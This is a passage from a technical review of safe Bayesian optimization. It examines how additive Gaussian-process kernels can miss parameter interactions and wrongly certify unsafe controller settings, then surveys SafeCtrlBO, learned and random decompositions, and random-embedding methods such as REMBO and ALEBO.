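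Running (1, 1) reveals the mistake but violates the safety constraint, and an optimizer that keeps the additive kernel afterwards still makes wrong predictions. No additive function can match all four measurements, and the kernel matrix cannot be inverted. In *An analytic comparison of regularization methods for Gaussian Processes*, Mohammadi, Le Riche and colleagues (2016) analyse the two usual remedies, a pseudoinverse and a small noise term added to the diagonal, and prove that the second approaches the first as the added term shrinks. The pseudoinverse replaces the measurements with the closest values that the model can produce. Here those values are 1.5 at the seed, 0.5 at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and −0.5 at (1, 1), all with zero variance. The failed trial has therefore raised the predicted margin at the seed by 50%.

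### Small interactions in many pairs

With more parameters, no single interaction has to be large. Suppose ten parameters each range from 0 to 1 and

g(x) = 1 − 0.1 Σᵢ<ⱼ xᵢxⱼ

Raising any two parameters to 1 while the rest stay at 0 lowers g to 0.9, which most engineers would consider comfortably safe. Raising all ten to 1 includes all 45 pairwise interactions and lowers g to 1 − 4.5 = −3.5. A first-order model fitted to separate measurements of each parameter predicts 10 × 1 − 9 × 1 = 1 at that setting, again with no uncertainty if the measurements are exact.

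The limit is much closer than the far corner. If all ten parameters rise together to a common value t, g equals 1 − 4.5t² and crosses zero near t = 0.47. With 20 parameters and the same coefficient, there are 190 pairs and g crosses zero near t = 0.23. Raising five of the ten parameters to their maximum while the others stay at zero also brings g exactly to the threshold, and raising a sixth takes it below.

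The example assumes that all interactions have the same sign. If each had a random sign instead, most would cancel, and the setting with all ten parameters at 1 would be unsafe only about 7 per cent of the time. Cancellation is unreliable when the parameters are similar in kind, such as gains that each make a loop more aggressive. An optimizer also selects settings where the objective is high, rather than at random.

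Testing the pairs one by one takes many trials because the effects are so small. The contrast for one pair combines four measurements, so its noise has standard deviation 2s. With s = 0.1 that is 0.2, twice the size of the interaction. Reducing the standard deviation to half the size of the interaction requires measuring each setting 16 times. The 45 pairs share the seed and the ten single-parameter settings, so there are 56 settings to measure and 896 trials in total.

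### Zero variance in optimization and in safety

Binois and Wycoff note in their survey that an additive model can have zero predictive variance at an untried setting. They call this a mild drawback for exploration, and hence for optimization. They add that a noise term eases the underlying problem with the kernel matrix.

That is a fair assessment for ordinary optimization. If the true value at the fourth corner is better than predicted, the optimizer may never try that setting and end up with a slightly worse one. If the true value is worse, the optimizer may try the setting, record one bad score and continue. An additive model may well make up for these losses by predicting better elsewhere. Durrande and colleagues tested this on a standard function that multiplies four one-parameter factors, where the separate effects of the parameters account for 95 per cent of the variance. From 40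 measurements, their additive model explained 90 per cent of the variation at new settings, compared with 82 per cent for a model with an ordinary product kernel.

The same function shows why a good average fit is weak evidence of safety. Its best additive approximation has a typical error of 0.09. At the corners where all four factors reach their maximum, the function equals 3 but the approximation equals 2.28, an error eight times as large. If the upper safety limit were 2.5, the additive model would classify settings well over the limit as safe. Interactions tend to be largest where several parameters are extreme together, and these settings contribute little to the average error.

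In safe optimization, the bad score at the fourth corner is the violation that the method was supposed to prevent. Suppose f has its own GP with a full kernel, while g has an additive one. The interval for f is widest at settings far from every trial, and SafeOpt favours settings with wide intervals, so it may well choose (1, 1) once it has certified that corner using the model of g.

A larger noise term does not solve the problem. Durrande and colleagues fit the noise variance along with the kernel and interpret it as the variance that an additive model cannot explain. On their test function the fitted value was 0.01, close to the true value of 0.008. But their 40 measurements were spread over the whole space. In the four-corner example, trials along the axes contain no trace of the interaction, so the fitted noise would include only sensor noise. A noise term also assumes that errors are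 independent across repeated trials and average out, whereas the interaction at a given setting is the same in every repeat.

### Adding a full-order term

A more principled repair is to let the model represent interactions while treating them as unlikely to be large. One adds the full kernel to the first-order kernel with a small weight w, so that g no longer has an infinite norm. By the norm bound of Wang and colleagues, the new term enters as

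‖g‖² ≤ ‖g_add‖² + ‖g_int‖² / w

where g_add is the additive part and g_int the interaction. If both have norm 1 and w is 0.01, the right-hand side is 101 and B has to be about 10, where 1 was enough before.

The repair works at the fourth corner. Under the full kernel, the interaction's values at four corners many lengthscales apart behave like independent unknowns with variance w, so their contrast has standard deviation 2√w, or 0.2. Without noise, the confidence width equals B and the interval at (1, 1) runs from about −1 to 3, so the optimizer no longer certifies that corner.

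The larger B also multiplies the standard deviation at every other setting, so intervals there are about ten times as wide for the same standard deviation. The relative increase is smaller when noise accounts for most of the confidence width. With R = 1, γ = 20 and δ = 0.01, raising B from 1 to 10 increases the width from 8.2 to 17.2. The table below shows the effect in the noiseless case for two parameters with the quadrotor's type of kernel. The last column is the distance along one axis that a single measurement with a margin of one can certify.

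| Assumed norm of the interaction | Weight w | Bound B | Lower bound at (1, 1) | Reach along an axis, in lengthscales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | no term | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 10.0 | −1.0 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 3.3 | −1.0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 | −1.4 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.73 |

If the interaction may have norm 1, none of these weights certifies the fourth corner. For small w, the interval at that corner extends about 2√(w + I²) to either side, where I is the assumed norm of the interaction, so reducing w further cannot bring this half-width below 2I. A very small weight also slows the search along the axes, shortening its steps from a third of a lengthscale to less than a tenth. The hedge is practical only in the last row, where the engineer has grounds to believe that the interaction is small. In the four-corner example, the interaction −2x₁x₂ is too large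 for this. It reaches −2, and under a kernel with k(x, x) = 1 a function's norm is never less than its largest absolute value, so the interaction's norm is at least 2. With w = 0.01, the formula would then put B at 20 or more.

Learning w from the data cannot replace that belief. The functions 1 − 2x₁x₂ and 1 produce identical measurements along the axes, so any fitting procedure would choose the same w for both.

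In ten parameters, the full-order term is a poor safeguard against a missing interaction. With the Matérn kernel and parameter ranges used earlier, the eight parameters that a pairwise interaction does not depend on multiply its norm by about 2,500. After squaring and dividing by 0.01, B is too large to certify anything beyond the seed. Duvenaud and colleagues describe an earlier model by Plate with only first-order and full-order terms, and report that the orders in between often carried most of the variance in their own experiments. The third order accounted for 99.7 per cent of it on a liver-disorder dataset and 81 per cent on a housing dataset. If the kernel also includes a second-order term, that term can represent a pairwise interaction with a reasonable norm. Wang and his co-authors included all six orders when they tuned the six coupled gains of a motor controller, but they acknowledge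 that including every order weakens the theoretical advantage over a full kernel.

Trials also do little to reduce the uncertainty from the full-order term. *Additive Covariance Kernels for High-Dimensional Gaussian Process Modeling* (Durrande, Ginsbourger and Roustant, 2011) reports simulations of functions that drew half their variance from an additive kernel and half from a full one, with ten measurements per parameter. As the number of parameters grew, the share of variance that the full kernel could explain soon fell to almost nothing, while the additive kernel still captured the additive trend. At any setting far from all trials, the interaction therefore remains about as uncertain as it was in the prior. With w = 0.01 and B = 10, this uncertainty alone lowers the lower bound by one unit. If the seed's margin is one, this uses up all of it, and a safe optimizer can certify only settings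 near the trials.

### Checking a small rectangle

An engineer can also test for an interaction directly by measuring all four corners of a rectangle and computing the contrast. The rectangle must be small enough that its fourth corner can be judged safe without assuming additivity. Statisticians call this a factorial experiment because it covers all combinations of the chosen values. If the contrast is clearly different from zero, g is not additive and the engineer has to drop the first-order kernel.

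For g = 1 − 2x₁x₂ and a square with one corner at the seed and sides of length a, the contrast is −2a². The rate limit L of the original SafeOpt can supply the independent certificate. On the unit square, this g changes by at most 2.83 per unit of distance, so the seed's margin of one certifies every point within 0.35 of it, including (0.25, 0.25). The contrast there is −0.125. With noise of 0.1 per trial, 11 repeats at each corner, or 44 trials in all, are needed before the contrast is two standard deviations from zero. At a = 0.5, one trial per corner would be enough, and at a = 0.1 the check would need 1,600 trials. The number of trials needed grows as the inverse fourth power of the side length, so the smallest rectangles, which are the easiest to certify, are also the least informative.

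Mohammadi and colleagues offer a more general version that uses all the data at once. Their model-data discrepancy is the squared distance between the measurements and the closest values the model can produce, divided by the squared size of the measurements. It ranges from 0, when model and data are compatible, to 1. In the example, the four corners of the unit square score 0.25, and those of the square with sides of 0.25 score 0.001. Any three corners score exactly 0, because an additive function can always match three. A low score is therefore weak evidence for the model unless the trials include combinations that could have contradicted it.

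Software should therefore not remove points from these four-point combinations automatically, because for a safety function, a disagreement among the four measurements is the most valuable information in the data. Durrande and colleagues suggest removing one of the points to make the kernel matrix invertible again, which also saves a trial. This loses nothing if the function is additive, but Mohammadi and colleagues point out that if the fourth measurement disagrees with the other three, dropping any of the four loses information.

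The check does not always require running the doubtful corner. Mohammadi and colleagues give an example in which two sets of three settings share the same missing corner, so an additive model predicts its value from each set. In the four-corner example, the second set could be (0.4, 0.4), (1, 0.4) and (0.4, 1), where g is 0.68, 0.2 and 0.2. These values predict −0.28 at (1, 1), whereas the original three predict 1. The difference of 1.28 is five times its standard deviation when the noise standard deviation is 0.1. All six settings are safe, but reaching (1, 0.4) still requires care because the margin there is only 0.2, while the additive model predicts 1. The optimizer would have to approach it in small steps, certifying their safety without assuming additivity.

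Even when the check on a small rectangle finds an interaction, it gives little information about how large the interaction becomes further out. Assuming the interaction grows in proportion to x₁x₂, the contrast at (1, 1) is 16 times the contrast at (0.25, 0.25), which gives the correct value of −2. The measurement error grows by the same factor, so after 44 trials the extrapolated contrast has a standard deviation of about 1. Given this estimate, the corner could be safe or far below the threshold.

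It is even harder to extrapolate from a check that finds no interaction. Suppose a function g equals 1 unless both parameters exceed ½, in which case it equals 1 − 8(x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½). Something like this can happen when an actuator reaches its limit only if two gains are high together. Every rectangle with both parameters at or below ½ has a contrast of exactly zero, so more precise measurements there would not reveal the interaction, yet g(1, 1) is again −1.

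Checks on pairs can also miss interactions among three or more parameters. The term −2x₁x₂x₃ is zero whenever any of the three parameters is zero, so it does not affect any rectangle that changes two parameters from the seed. With ten parameters, there are 120 triples to test after the 45 pairs.

To test whether small interactions accumulate, one can raise all ten parameters together and compare the resulting change with the sum of the ten separate changes. In the ten-parameter example, moving every parameter to 0.3 gives g = 0.595, while the additive prediction is 1. Placing this difference two standard deviations from zero takes about 100 trials, nearly half of them at the seed, compared with 896 trials for testing the pairs separately. The result applies only to that direction, and interactions of opposite sign that cancel along it can add up along another.

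## Additive safe optimization in practice

Checking for interactions between parameters can take hundreds of trials, more than most hardware allows. Practical additive methods therefore either assume a structure or learn it from the trials they run anyway. Wang and colleagues' SafeCtrlBO assumes one. It is designed for controllers with roughly 6 to 20 coupled gains, such as those in a motor drive where a speed loop sets the current targets for two inner loops.

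### The two stages of SafeCtrlBO

Before the first trial, the engineer chooses which orders of interaction the kernel includes, the weight of each order, and a lengthscale and variance for every gain. SafeCtrlBO then fits one additive GP to the objective f and one to each safety function. Starting from a setting known to be safe, it works through these steps:

1. Compute the certified safe set from the lower bounds of all the safety functions.
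2. Find the boundary of that set. A certified candidate belongs to the boundary if its smallest margin (lower bound minus threshold) is below a small tolerance.
3. Run the boundary candidate where the posterior standard deviation of any safety function is largest, and update the GPs. Repeat steps 1 to 3 for a fixed number of rounds.
4. From then on, run the certified candidate with the highest upper bound on f.

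Steps 2 and 3 replace SafeOpt's search for expanders, which has to check every pair of one certified and one uncertified candidate. With 1,000 certified and 9,000 uncertified candidates, that search covers nine million pairs, while finding the boundary takes one pass through the 1,000 certified candidates. On a motor with six gains, the change cut computation time per trial from about 48 seconds to 28.

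With a single safety function g and zero tolerance, the posterior mean at a boundary candidate lies exactly βσ above the threshold. The most uncertain boundary candidate therefore also has the highest predicted value of g, so the search expands in that direction.

The boundary rule finds the most informative trial only if uncertainty grows along each straight line from a tested setting to the boundary. This condition holds after a single exact measurement under a squared-exponential kernel with lengthscale ℓ and prior variance one, because the posterior variance at distance d from the measurement is 1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²), which increases with d. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the condition can fail once there are several measurements, and they call the rule a heuristic when it does.

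An additive kernel makes such failures easy to produce. In the earlier example with trials at (0, 0), (a, 0) and (0, b), the posterior standard deviation on the line from (a, 0) to (a, b) is 0.1 at the start, 0.80 halfway and 0.17 at the end, because the trial at (0, b) gives information about (a, b) but not about the settings in between.

A failure of this kind uses extra trials but does not endanger safety, because the boundary rule only chooses among certified settings. A false additive kernel, however, can make the certification itself wrong. In the four-corner example, SafeCtrlBO with a first-order kernel would certify the unsafe corner with such a large margin that the corner would not be on the boundary. The expansion stage would therefore skip it, but the maximization stage would run it as soon as f looked best there.

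### What the two theorems bound

Wang and colleagues give one theorem for each stage. The first states how many expansion trials are enough to narrow every safety interval in the reachable region to a width of ε. For a first-order squared-exponential kernel, the number is

t* ≥ ∏ⱼ ⌈σ_f √D Lⱼ / (ℓⱼ e)⌉

The product runs over all D parameters. Lⱼ is the length of the region along parameter j, ℓⱼ is the lengthscale for that parameter, and σ_f² is the prior variance of each one-parameter part. Without noise, e is ε/(2β). Noise makes e smaller and increases the number of trials.

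Suppose six gains each range over 14 lengthscales, the total prior variance is one, the confidence width is 2 and ε is 1. Each gain then contributes a factor of 56, so the bound is 56^6, or about 31 billion trials. The bound grows exponentially with the number of parameters even though the kernel allows no interactions between them.

The theorem requires so many trials because its proof never uses additivity. The proof covers the region with a fine grid and bounds the uncertainty at each setting using only the nearest trial. But if each entire axis is safe, noise-free trials at 56 values along each axis, 331 in total, would determine a first-order function at all 31 billion grid points. With noise, more trials are needed, but still far fewer than the theorem's number. The theorem also assumes that the boundary rule covers the region finely enough, which Wang and colleagues do not prove.

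The maximization theorem does benefit from additivity. After T trials in the second stage, the best setting found is within

2β_T √(2γ_T / T)

of the best in the region. The number of parameters enters only through the information gain γ, which also affects β. With the values calculated earlier for ten parameters and B = 2, the bound for a first-order kernel falls from 12.6 after 100 trials to 8.5 after 1,000. For the full kernel it rises from 18 to 47. However, a function with norm at most 2 cannot vary by more than 4 when k(x, x) = 1, so none of these numbers constrains anything yet. The theorem also presupposes that the expansion stage has finished mapping the region, so a guarantee for the whole run still includes the exponential number of expansion trials.

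### Tests on known functions

Wang and colleagues compared SafeCtrlBO with other safe methods on three standard functions: Camelback with two parameters, Hartmann with six and a Gaussian peak with ten. Each method ran 100 times per function, each time from a random safe setting. A run lasted 150 trials on Camelback and 200 on the others. SafeCtrlBO spent the first 15 trials of each run on expansion for Camelback and the first 50 for the others.

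The comparison also included DuMBO, an additive optimizer with no safety limits, which Bardou, Thiran and Begin (2023) introduced in *Relaxing the Additivity Constraints in Decentralized No-Regret High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*. DuMBO found the best settings on all three functions, but fell below the safety threshold in 1,009, 3,820 and 12,557 trials (7, 19 and 63 per cent). None of the safe methods violated a threshold. Among them, SafeCtrlBO was competitive on every function and benefited from its additive kernel on those with six and ten parameters. A version with the boundary rule but an ordinary kernel did no worse than StageOpt with swarms, so the simpler expansion rule does not seem to have reduced performance on these functions.

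Zero unsafe runs in 100 is good evidence that failures were rare, but it is also consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3 per cent per run. Wang and colleagues set the kernels by hand for SafeCtrlBO and the swarm methods, and they do not state which interaction orders SafeCtrlBO used here. Someone who has a formula for the test function can adjust a kernel until violations stop, but on an unknown machine every failed adjustment would be an unsafe trial.

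The ten-parameter function is also an easy test of additivity. It is exp(−4‖x‖²) with a threshold of 0.1, a product of ten one-parameter factors, so it contains interactions of every order. But the additive prediction is too cautious when all ten parameters move 0.2 away from the peak. Adding up the separate changes predicts −0.48, while the true value is 0.20.

The additive rule can be too optimistic when one parameter moves towards the peak and another moves away. Even then, the combined setting is at least as safe as the one where only the second parameter has moved, which the optimizer has already found to be safe. The rule can approve an unsafe setting on the Gaussian peak only if at least three parameters change, one towards the peak and two away from it. On the function 1 − 2x₁x₂, two changes are enough, so approving no unsafe settings on the Gaussian peak is weak evidence that the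 rule is safe on functions of that kind.

### Tests on a motor

The hardware test tuned the six gains of a motor's speed controller. The score rewarded a short settling time, little overshoot and a small steady-state error, which is the gap that remains between the actual and the demanded speed. There were three limits:

- The score had to stay above a minimum.
- The steady-state error had to stay below 2.5 radians per second.
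- The energy of the control signal had to stay below a maximum, to protect the hardware from excessive current.

Wang and colleagues treat the energy limit as a hard safety constraint and the other two as soft engineering limits. They ran each method five times for 100 trials.

| Method | Best score | Overshoot (rad/s) | Settling time (s) | Limits monitored | Violations in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
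| Starting controller | 11.7 | 11.8 | 0.30 | – | – |
| SafeCtrlBO | 28.8 | 1.0 | 0.28 | 3 | 39 |
| StageOpt with swarms | 23.7 | 6.1 | 0.33 | 3 | 61 |
| SafeOpt with swarms | 21.4 | 3.3 | 1.72 | 3 | 39 |
| Line search, gradient direction | 14.7 | 1.0 | 0.99 | 1 | 4 |
| Line search, one gain at a time | 13.3 | 9.7 | 0.43 | 1 | 1 |
| Line search, random direction | 12.2 | 10.7 | 0.48 | 1 | 5 |

SafeCtrlBO improved fastest and found the best controller. The size of its lead is uncertain because the published scores do not match the published formula. Applying the formula to the listed settling times, overshoots and errors gives 42.7 for SafeCtrlBO, 34.2 for StageOpt with swarms, 26.0 for the starting controller and 8.9 for SafeOpt with swarms. SafeCtrlBO ranks first in both the published and recalculated scores, but the recalculated scores put SafeOpt with swarms below the starting controller.

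The violation counts should also be compared with care, because the three line-search methods monitored only the score. Their low counts exclude any violations of the steady-state error and energy limits. Most of SafeCtrlBO's 39 violations were also of the minimum score, and a smaller number were of the steady-state error limit. Wang and colleagues report no violation of the energy limit.

"Soft" refers only to the consequences of breaking a limit, so predictions for soft limits should be just as reliable. SafeCtrlBO ran only settings that its GPs had certified for all three limits. Under a valid guarantee with δ = 0.05, at least 95 per cent of runs would contain no true violation. Some of the 39 may be safe settings with unlucky measurements, since repeated trials of the same gains gave slightly different results and the expansion stage is designed to work close to the thresholds. If measurement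 noise does not explain the violations, the assumed norms, noise or kernels must have been wrong for this motor.

The additive kernel is not clearly the cause of the violations, because SafeOpt with an ordinary kernel had just as many. SafeCtrlBO's kernel for this motor included all six orders of interaction, so the results support using an additive kernel to give some weight to simple explanations, but they do not test the assumption that high-order interactions are absent.

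Wang and colleagues recommend adding physical interlocks, emergency shutdown or a separate safety filter to critical machines. They advise against relying on the optimizer alone to protect a drone, which a single bad controller can crash.

### Choosing the interaction orders

Including every order is slow, and the computation grows with the number of gains. In *Robotic Control Optimization Through Kernel Selection in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) instead used data to choose three orders out of nine. They tested this on a simulated quadrotor following a figure of eight, with nine gains in its three position controllers. The score included a penalty for flights that ended early, usually because the quadrotor hit the edge of its space, and a negative score counted as unsafe.

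They first ran 36 settings from a Latin hypercube, a design that divides each gain's range into equal slices and samples every slice once. They then calculated a regularized fitting error for each order, approximating the kernel matrix to save time, and averaged the error over 1,000 random repeats. Orders 2, 3 and 4 had the lowest errors. With these orders, the optimizer reached a score of about 81 after roughly 80 trials. The same method with orders 1 and 9 never exceeded 80 in 150 trials, and a line-search method reached 68.6 in 200 trials.

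The chosen order, 4, beat order 5 by only 0.5 per cent, and the gap between the best and worst of the nine orders was 12 per cent. Multiplying a kernel by a constant greater than one also lowers the error measure. If each base kernel has a maximum value of one, the fourth-order kernel, a sum of 126 products, has a maximum of 126, compared with 9 for the first-order kernel and 1 for the ninth-order kernel. Zheng and colleagues do not mention rescaling the kernels, so part of the difference may reflect their size rather than their fit.

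A more serious problem for safe tuning is how Zheng and colleagues obtained the 36 samples. A Latin hypercube includes settings near both ends of every gain's range, and they do not mention screening the samples for safety. A bad sample does no damage in a simulator, but on a real quadrotor these would have been 36 unprotected flights before the safe optimizer started. Their claim that no trials were unsafe also covers only the iterations after the first 20.

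Samples from the certified safe set would avoid this risk but, like the small rectangles discussed earlier, would contain less information about interactions.

### Learning which parameters interact

Choosing the kernel's order still leaves every group of that many parameters in the model. With nine gains, the second-order kernel includes all 36 pairs, even though the gains in most pairs may not interact. Several methods try to learn which parameters to group, but they were developed for ordinary optimization without safety constraints, where a wrong group only worsens performance.

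*Batched High-dimensional Bayesian Optimization via Structural Kernel Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2017) uses Gibbs sampling to divide the parameters into disjoint groups. For each parameter in turn, the sampler calculates how well the model would fit the data with that parameter in each possible group. It then reassigns the parameter at random, favouring groups that give a better fit and, to a lesser extent, groups that are already large. After many passes, the optimizer uses the grouping that fits best.

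The sampler was tested on random additive functions with groups of at most three parameters. The table shows how often two parameters that belonged together ended up in the same group.

| Number of parameters | 50 measurements | 150 measurements | 250 measurements | 450 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
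| 50 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

With ten parameters and 50 measurements, the sampler missed about four out of five pairs that belonged together, but it kept unrelated parameters apart with a success rate of 0.88. For a safety function, missing an interaction is the worse error. Grouping unrelated parameters slows learning, whereas separating two that interact removes their interaction from the model and can make the certificate false. The test functions varied quickly, which made their structure hard to learn, but the measurements came from random settings across the whole domain, which are more informative than the data a safe optimizer would have.

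DuMBO, by Bardou and colleagues, also learns the groups but does not limit their size. It starts with all the parameters in a single group, samples alternative decompositions that fit the data, and averages the rule for choosing the next trial over these samples. To keep the computation manageable, it optimizes each group separately and passes messages between the groups until their values for shared parameters match.

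On the Powell function, which has 24 parameters in groups of four, DuMBO came within 496 of the optimum, while an additive method restricted to groups of at most three got no closer than 7,937. In this example, setting the limit on group size too low led to much worse settings but posed no safety risk.

DuMBO's no-regret guarantee deserves an independent check. Bardou and colleagues equate the total posterior standard deviation with the square root of the sum of the parts' variances. This holds for independent parts, but a measurement of their sum makes them dependent. In the earlier example where an exact measurement fixes the total of two parts, their formula gives 0.71, while the true standard deviation is zero. They then derive the guarantee from an earlier proof whose bound contains the sum of the parts' standard deviations, and the published proof for Add-GP-UCB failed at this same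 sum.

*High-dimensional Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization with Learned Variable Interactions* (Wang, Huang et al., 2026) describes a method meant to detect interactions without extra trials. The method trains a classifier to predict which of two settings has the higher objective. It then changes two parameters separately and together, and uses the classifier to compare the resulting settings. It treats the parameters as interacting if changing one improves the objective at one value of the other but worsens it at another value.

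Such reversals matter for optimization because they mean the best value of one parameter depends on the other. Safety also depends on magnitudes. Under g = 1 − 2x₁x₂, raising x₁ does not increase g at any value of x₂, so there is no reversal to find. Even a perfect classifier would treat the two parameters as separate and miss the interaction that makes the far corner unsafe.

On a standard test problem, the classifier's grouping accuracy fell from 90.7 per cent with 10 parameters to 73.8 per cent with 100. The method also did worse than two competing methods on a trajectory-planning problem with 60 strongly coupled parameters, and its developers suggest that it may have left out important dependencies between groups.

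### Random groups instead of learned ones

In *Are Random Decompositions all we need in High Dimensional Bayesian Optimisation?*, Ziomek and Bou-Ammar (2023) give an example of learned groups failing on a function of two parameters. The function looks additive in the region of the initial samples, but its highest peak is elsewhere, where the parameters interact. A method that learned tree-structured groups from the data put the parameters in separate groups and got stuck at a lower peak.

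Their own algorithm, RDUCB, chooses groups of parameters without using the data. Each round it draws a random tree, a set of parameter pairs without cycles, and uses the corresponding additive kernel. On the same function it eventually found the higher peak. It also outperformed the learned trees on most of the larger problems, including one with 250 parameters, although the learned trees were sometimes slightly better with few parameters.

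Ziomek and Bou-Ammar prove a regret bound with a mismatch term for each round. This term is the largest difference between f and the closest function that the round's kernel can represent. When an adversary chooses f, drawing trees uniformly at random minimizes the expected total mismatch among all rules that ignore the data and use trees of a given size.

This is a sensible compromise for optimization, since a wrong tree in one round may waste one trial. If the same trees modelled g, each round's certificates would depend on that round's tree. A tree on ten parameters contains at most 9 of the 45 pairs, so any particular interaction would be missing from the safety model in at least four rounds out of five.

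### Why the choice of kernel affects the guarantee

The confidence width used in safe optimization comes from a theorem that holds for a kernel fixed before the first measurement. If the optimizer picks the kernel after seeing the data, the choice depends on the measurement noise, and the theorem no longer applies. The selected kernel may be one whose error bars are wrong because of that noise.

Replacing δ with δ/K, where K is the number of possible kernels, repairs this part of the guarantee, because the bounds for all K kernels then hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. Ten parameters can be divided into disjoint groups in 115,975 ways. With the values used earlier, allowing for all of these divisions raises the confidence width only from 9.2 to 10.6.

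The repair works only if g has norm at most B under whichever kernel the optimizer selects. No choice of δ helps if that kernel leaves out an interaction that g contains. Using one set of trials to choose the kernel and another to certify settings removes the dependence on noise, but the chosen kernel may also leave out such an interaction.

Data from safe trials can also favour the wrong kernel. In the earlier example, g = 1 − 2x₁x₂, suppose the optimizer has run (0, 0), (0.5, 0), (1, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0, 1) and measured 1 each time, with noise of 0.1. With the quadrotor's lengthscale and a total prior variance of one, these measurements are about six times as likely under the first-order kernel as under the full kernel, because under the first-order kernel g tends to be similar at points that share a parameter value. A method that selects the kernel with the best fit would choose the first-order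 one. With a confidence width of 2, its lower bound at the unsafe corner (1, 1) would be 0.63.

Averaging over the two kernels, as DuMBO does when it chooses trials, would not prevent the mistake. If the kernels have equal prior weight, the first-order kernel's posterior weight is 0.86. The full kernel's lower bound at (1, 1) is −2, so the weighted average of the two lower bounds is 0.26, and the optimizer would still certify the corner as safe.

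Taking the lowest of the bounds does prevent it. The engineer fixes a list of kernels before the first trial, and the optimizer certifies a setting only if every kernel on the list does. If g satisfies the norm assumption under even one of them, that kernel's bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ, and every certified setting must meet it. The engineer doesn't need to know which kernel that is. However, a list containing the full kernel can never certify more than the full kernel does alone. To benefit from additivity, the engineer needs a reason to leave the full kernel out, and the safe trials in this example don't provide one.

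## Searching inside a random low-dimensional slice

An engineer who cannot justify leaving interactions out of the safety model can keep the full kernel for g and search only a slice, moving from a safe setting in a few directions. The easiest way to choose these directions is at random. Binois and Wycoff note that random structures avoid the risk of estimating a structure badly from scarce data, although the randomness adds its own bias and variance.

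### Why a random slice can contain the optimum

Wang, Hutter, Zoghi and colleagues (2013), in *Bayesian Optimization in a Billion Dimensions via Random Embeddings*, introduced REMBO, an optimizer without safety limits. It draws a matrix A with D rows, d columns and independent standard normal entries. It then searches over d latent variables y and tries the setting x = Ay. With D = 100 and d = 2, each of the 100 parameters is a fixed random combination of y₁ and y₂.

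REMBO relies on the objective f having a low effective dimension dₑ, the smallest number of directions on which f really depends. If d is at least dₑ, then with probability one every setting x has a counterpart y with f(Ay) = f(x), so the slice contains a point as good as the optimum. To prove this, let the columns of Φ be dₑ perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions that matter. Then f(x) depends only on Φᵀx, and y is a counterpart of x if

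ΦᵀAy = Φᵀx

These are dₑ equations in d unknowns. The entries of ΦᵀA are again independent standard normal variables, so the matrix has full rank with probability one and a solution exists. The engineer needs to know roughly how many directions matter, but not which ones.

This argument does not depend on the total number of parameters. Hutter and colleagues padded a standard two-parameter test function with irrelevant parameters, and REMBO did as well with a billion parameters as with 25. It did less well at tuning a classifier that recognizes body parts in depth images, where all 14 parameters seemed to matter. With three latent variables, it beat random search but did worse than ordinary Bayesian optimization.

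### Limits on the parameters

The theorem assumes that every parameter can take any value. Suppose instead that 100 parameters must each stay between −1 and 1, f depends only on x₁, and the best value is x₁ = 0.8. If the slice is a line and the random entry for x₁ is 0.2, the line reaches the optimum at y = 4, where about 79 of the other 99 parameters are outside their limits.

REMBO clips each of those parameters to its nearest limit. Clipping does no harm in the example because f does not depend on them. For functions of dₑ individual parameters, Hutter and colleagues prove that an optimum lies within a distance dₑ/ε of y = 0 with probability at least 1 − ε. For two relevant parameters and ε = 0.05, the distance is 40, which is too far to search well, so in practice they limit each latent variable to between −√d and √d. With d = 2, this smaller range missed the optimum in 13 of 50 runs.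 They therefore divided the trials among four independent slices, which reduces the chance that all of them miss to about 0.5 per cent.

Clipping also makes f harder to model. In *Re-Examining Linear Embeddings for High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, Letham, Calandra and colleagues (2020) found that with more than two latent variables, nearly all of REMBO's search range maps outside the limits. Clipping moves those points onto the faces of the box. f varies with y at a different rate on each face, but an ordinary kernel on y assumes the same rate everywhere.

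Nayebi, Munteanu and Poloczek avoided clipping in 2019 with HeSBO, which ties each parameter to one randomly chosen latent variable with a random sign, so that xᵢ = yⱼ or xᵢ = −yⱼ. If every latent variable stays between −1 and 1, so does every parameter. But two relevant parameters may be tied to the same latent variable, and the search can then reach only settings where they are equal or opposite. If six parameters matter and there are 12 latent variables, the chance that all six are tied to different ones is 12 × 11 × 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 / 12⁶, or 22 per cent.

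ALEBO, the method of Letham and colleagues, goes back to general directions but allows only values of y that keep every parameter within its limits. These constraints are linear in y, so standard software can handle them. The table compares the probability that the slice contains an optimum when six of 100 parameters matter and every location of the optimum is equally likely.

| Latent variables | HeSBO | ALEBO |
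|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2% | nearly 0 |
| 12 | 22% | about 50% |
| 20 | 44% | nearly 100% |

ALEBO also changes the kernel. If f varies at different rates along its own few directions, each latent variable moves f along several of them at once, and a kernel with one lengthscale per latent variable cannot represent this. Letham and colleagues show that the covariance between two points on the slice should be

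σ² exp(−(y − y′)ᵀ Γ (y − y′))

where σ² is the prior variance and Γ is a symmetric matrix with d rows and columns that ALEBO estimates from the data. They tested this on a six-parameter function hidden among 100 parameters, using 100 measurements that needed no clipping. The ordinary kernel learned nothing and predicted the average everywhere, while the corrected kernel predicted new points accurately. On a simulated six-legged robot with 72 parameters, ALEBO found better gaits than the other random-slice methods, but an evolutionary method with no model at all beat it.

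All these methods need a value for d before the search starts. Papenmeier, Nardi and Poloczek removed this requirement in 2022 with BAxUS, which begins with a few latent variables, each tied to many parameters as in HeSBO. When progress stalls, it splits each latent variable into several and divides the tied parameters among them. The new variables can all take the old one's value, so every earlier setting also lies on the larger slice and its measurement can be reused. Papenmeier's thesis *Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions* (2025) presents this as a way to optimize without estimating the effective dimension. *Automated Random Embedding for Practical Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Effective Dimension* (2026) instead chooses the dimension of the slice with bandit algorithms, which learn by trial which of several options works best.

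### The safety certificate on a slice

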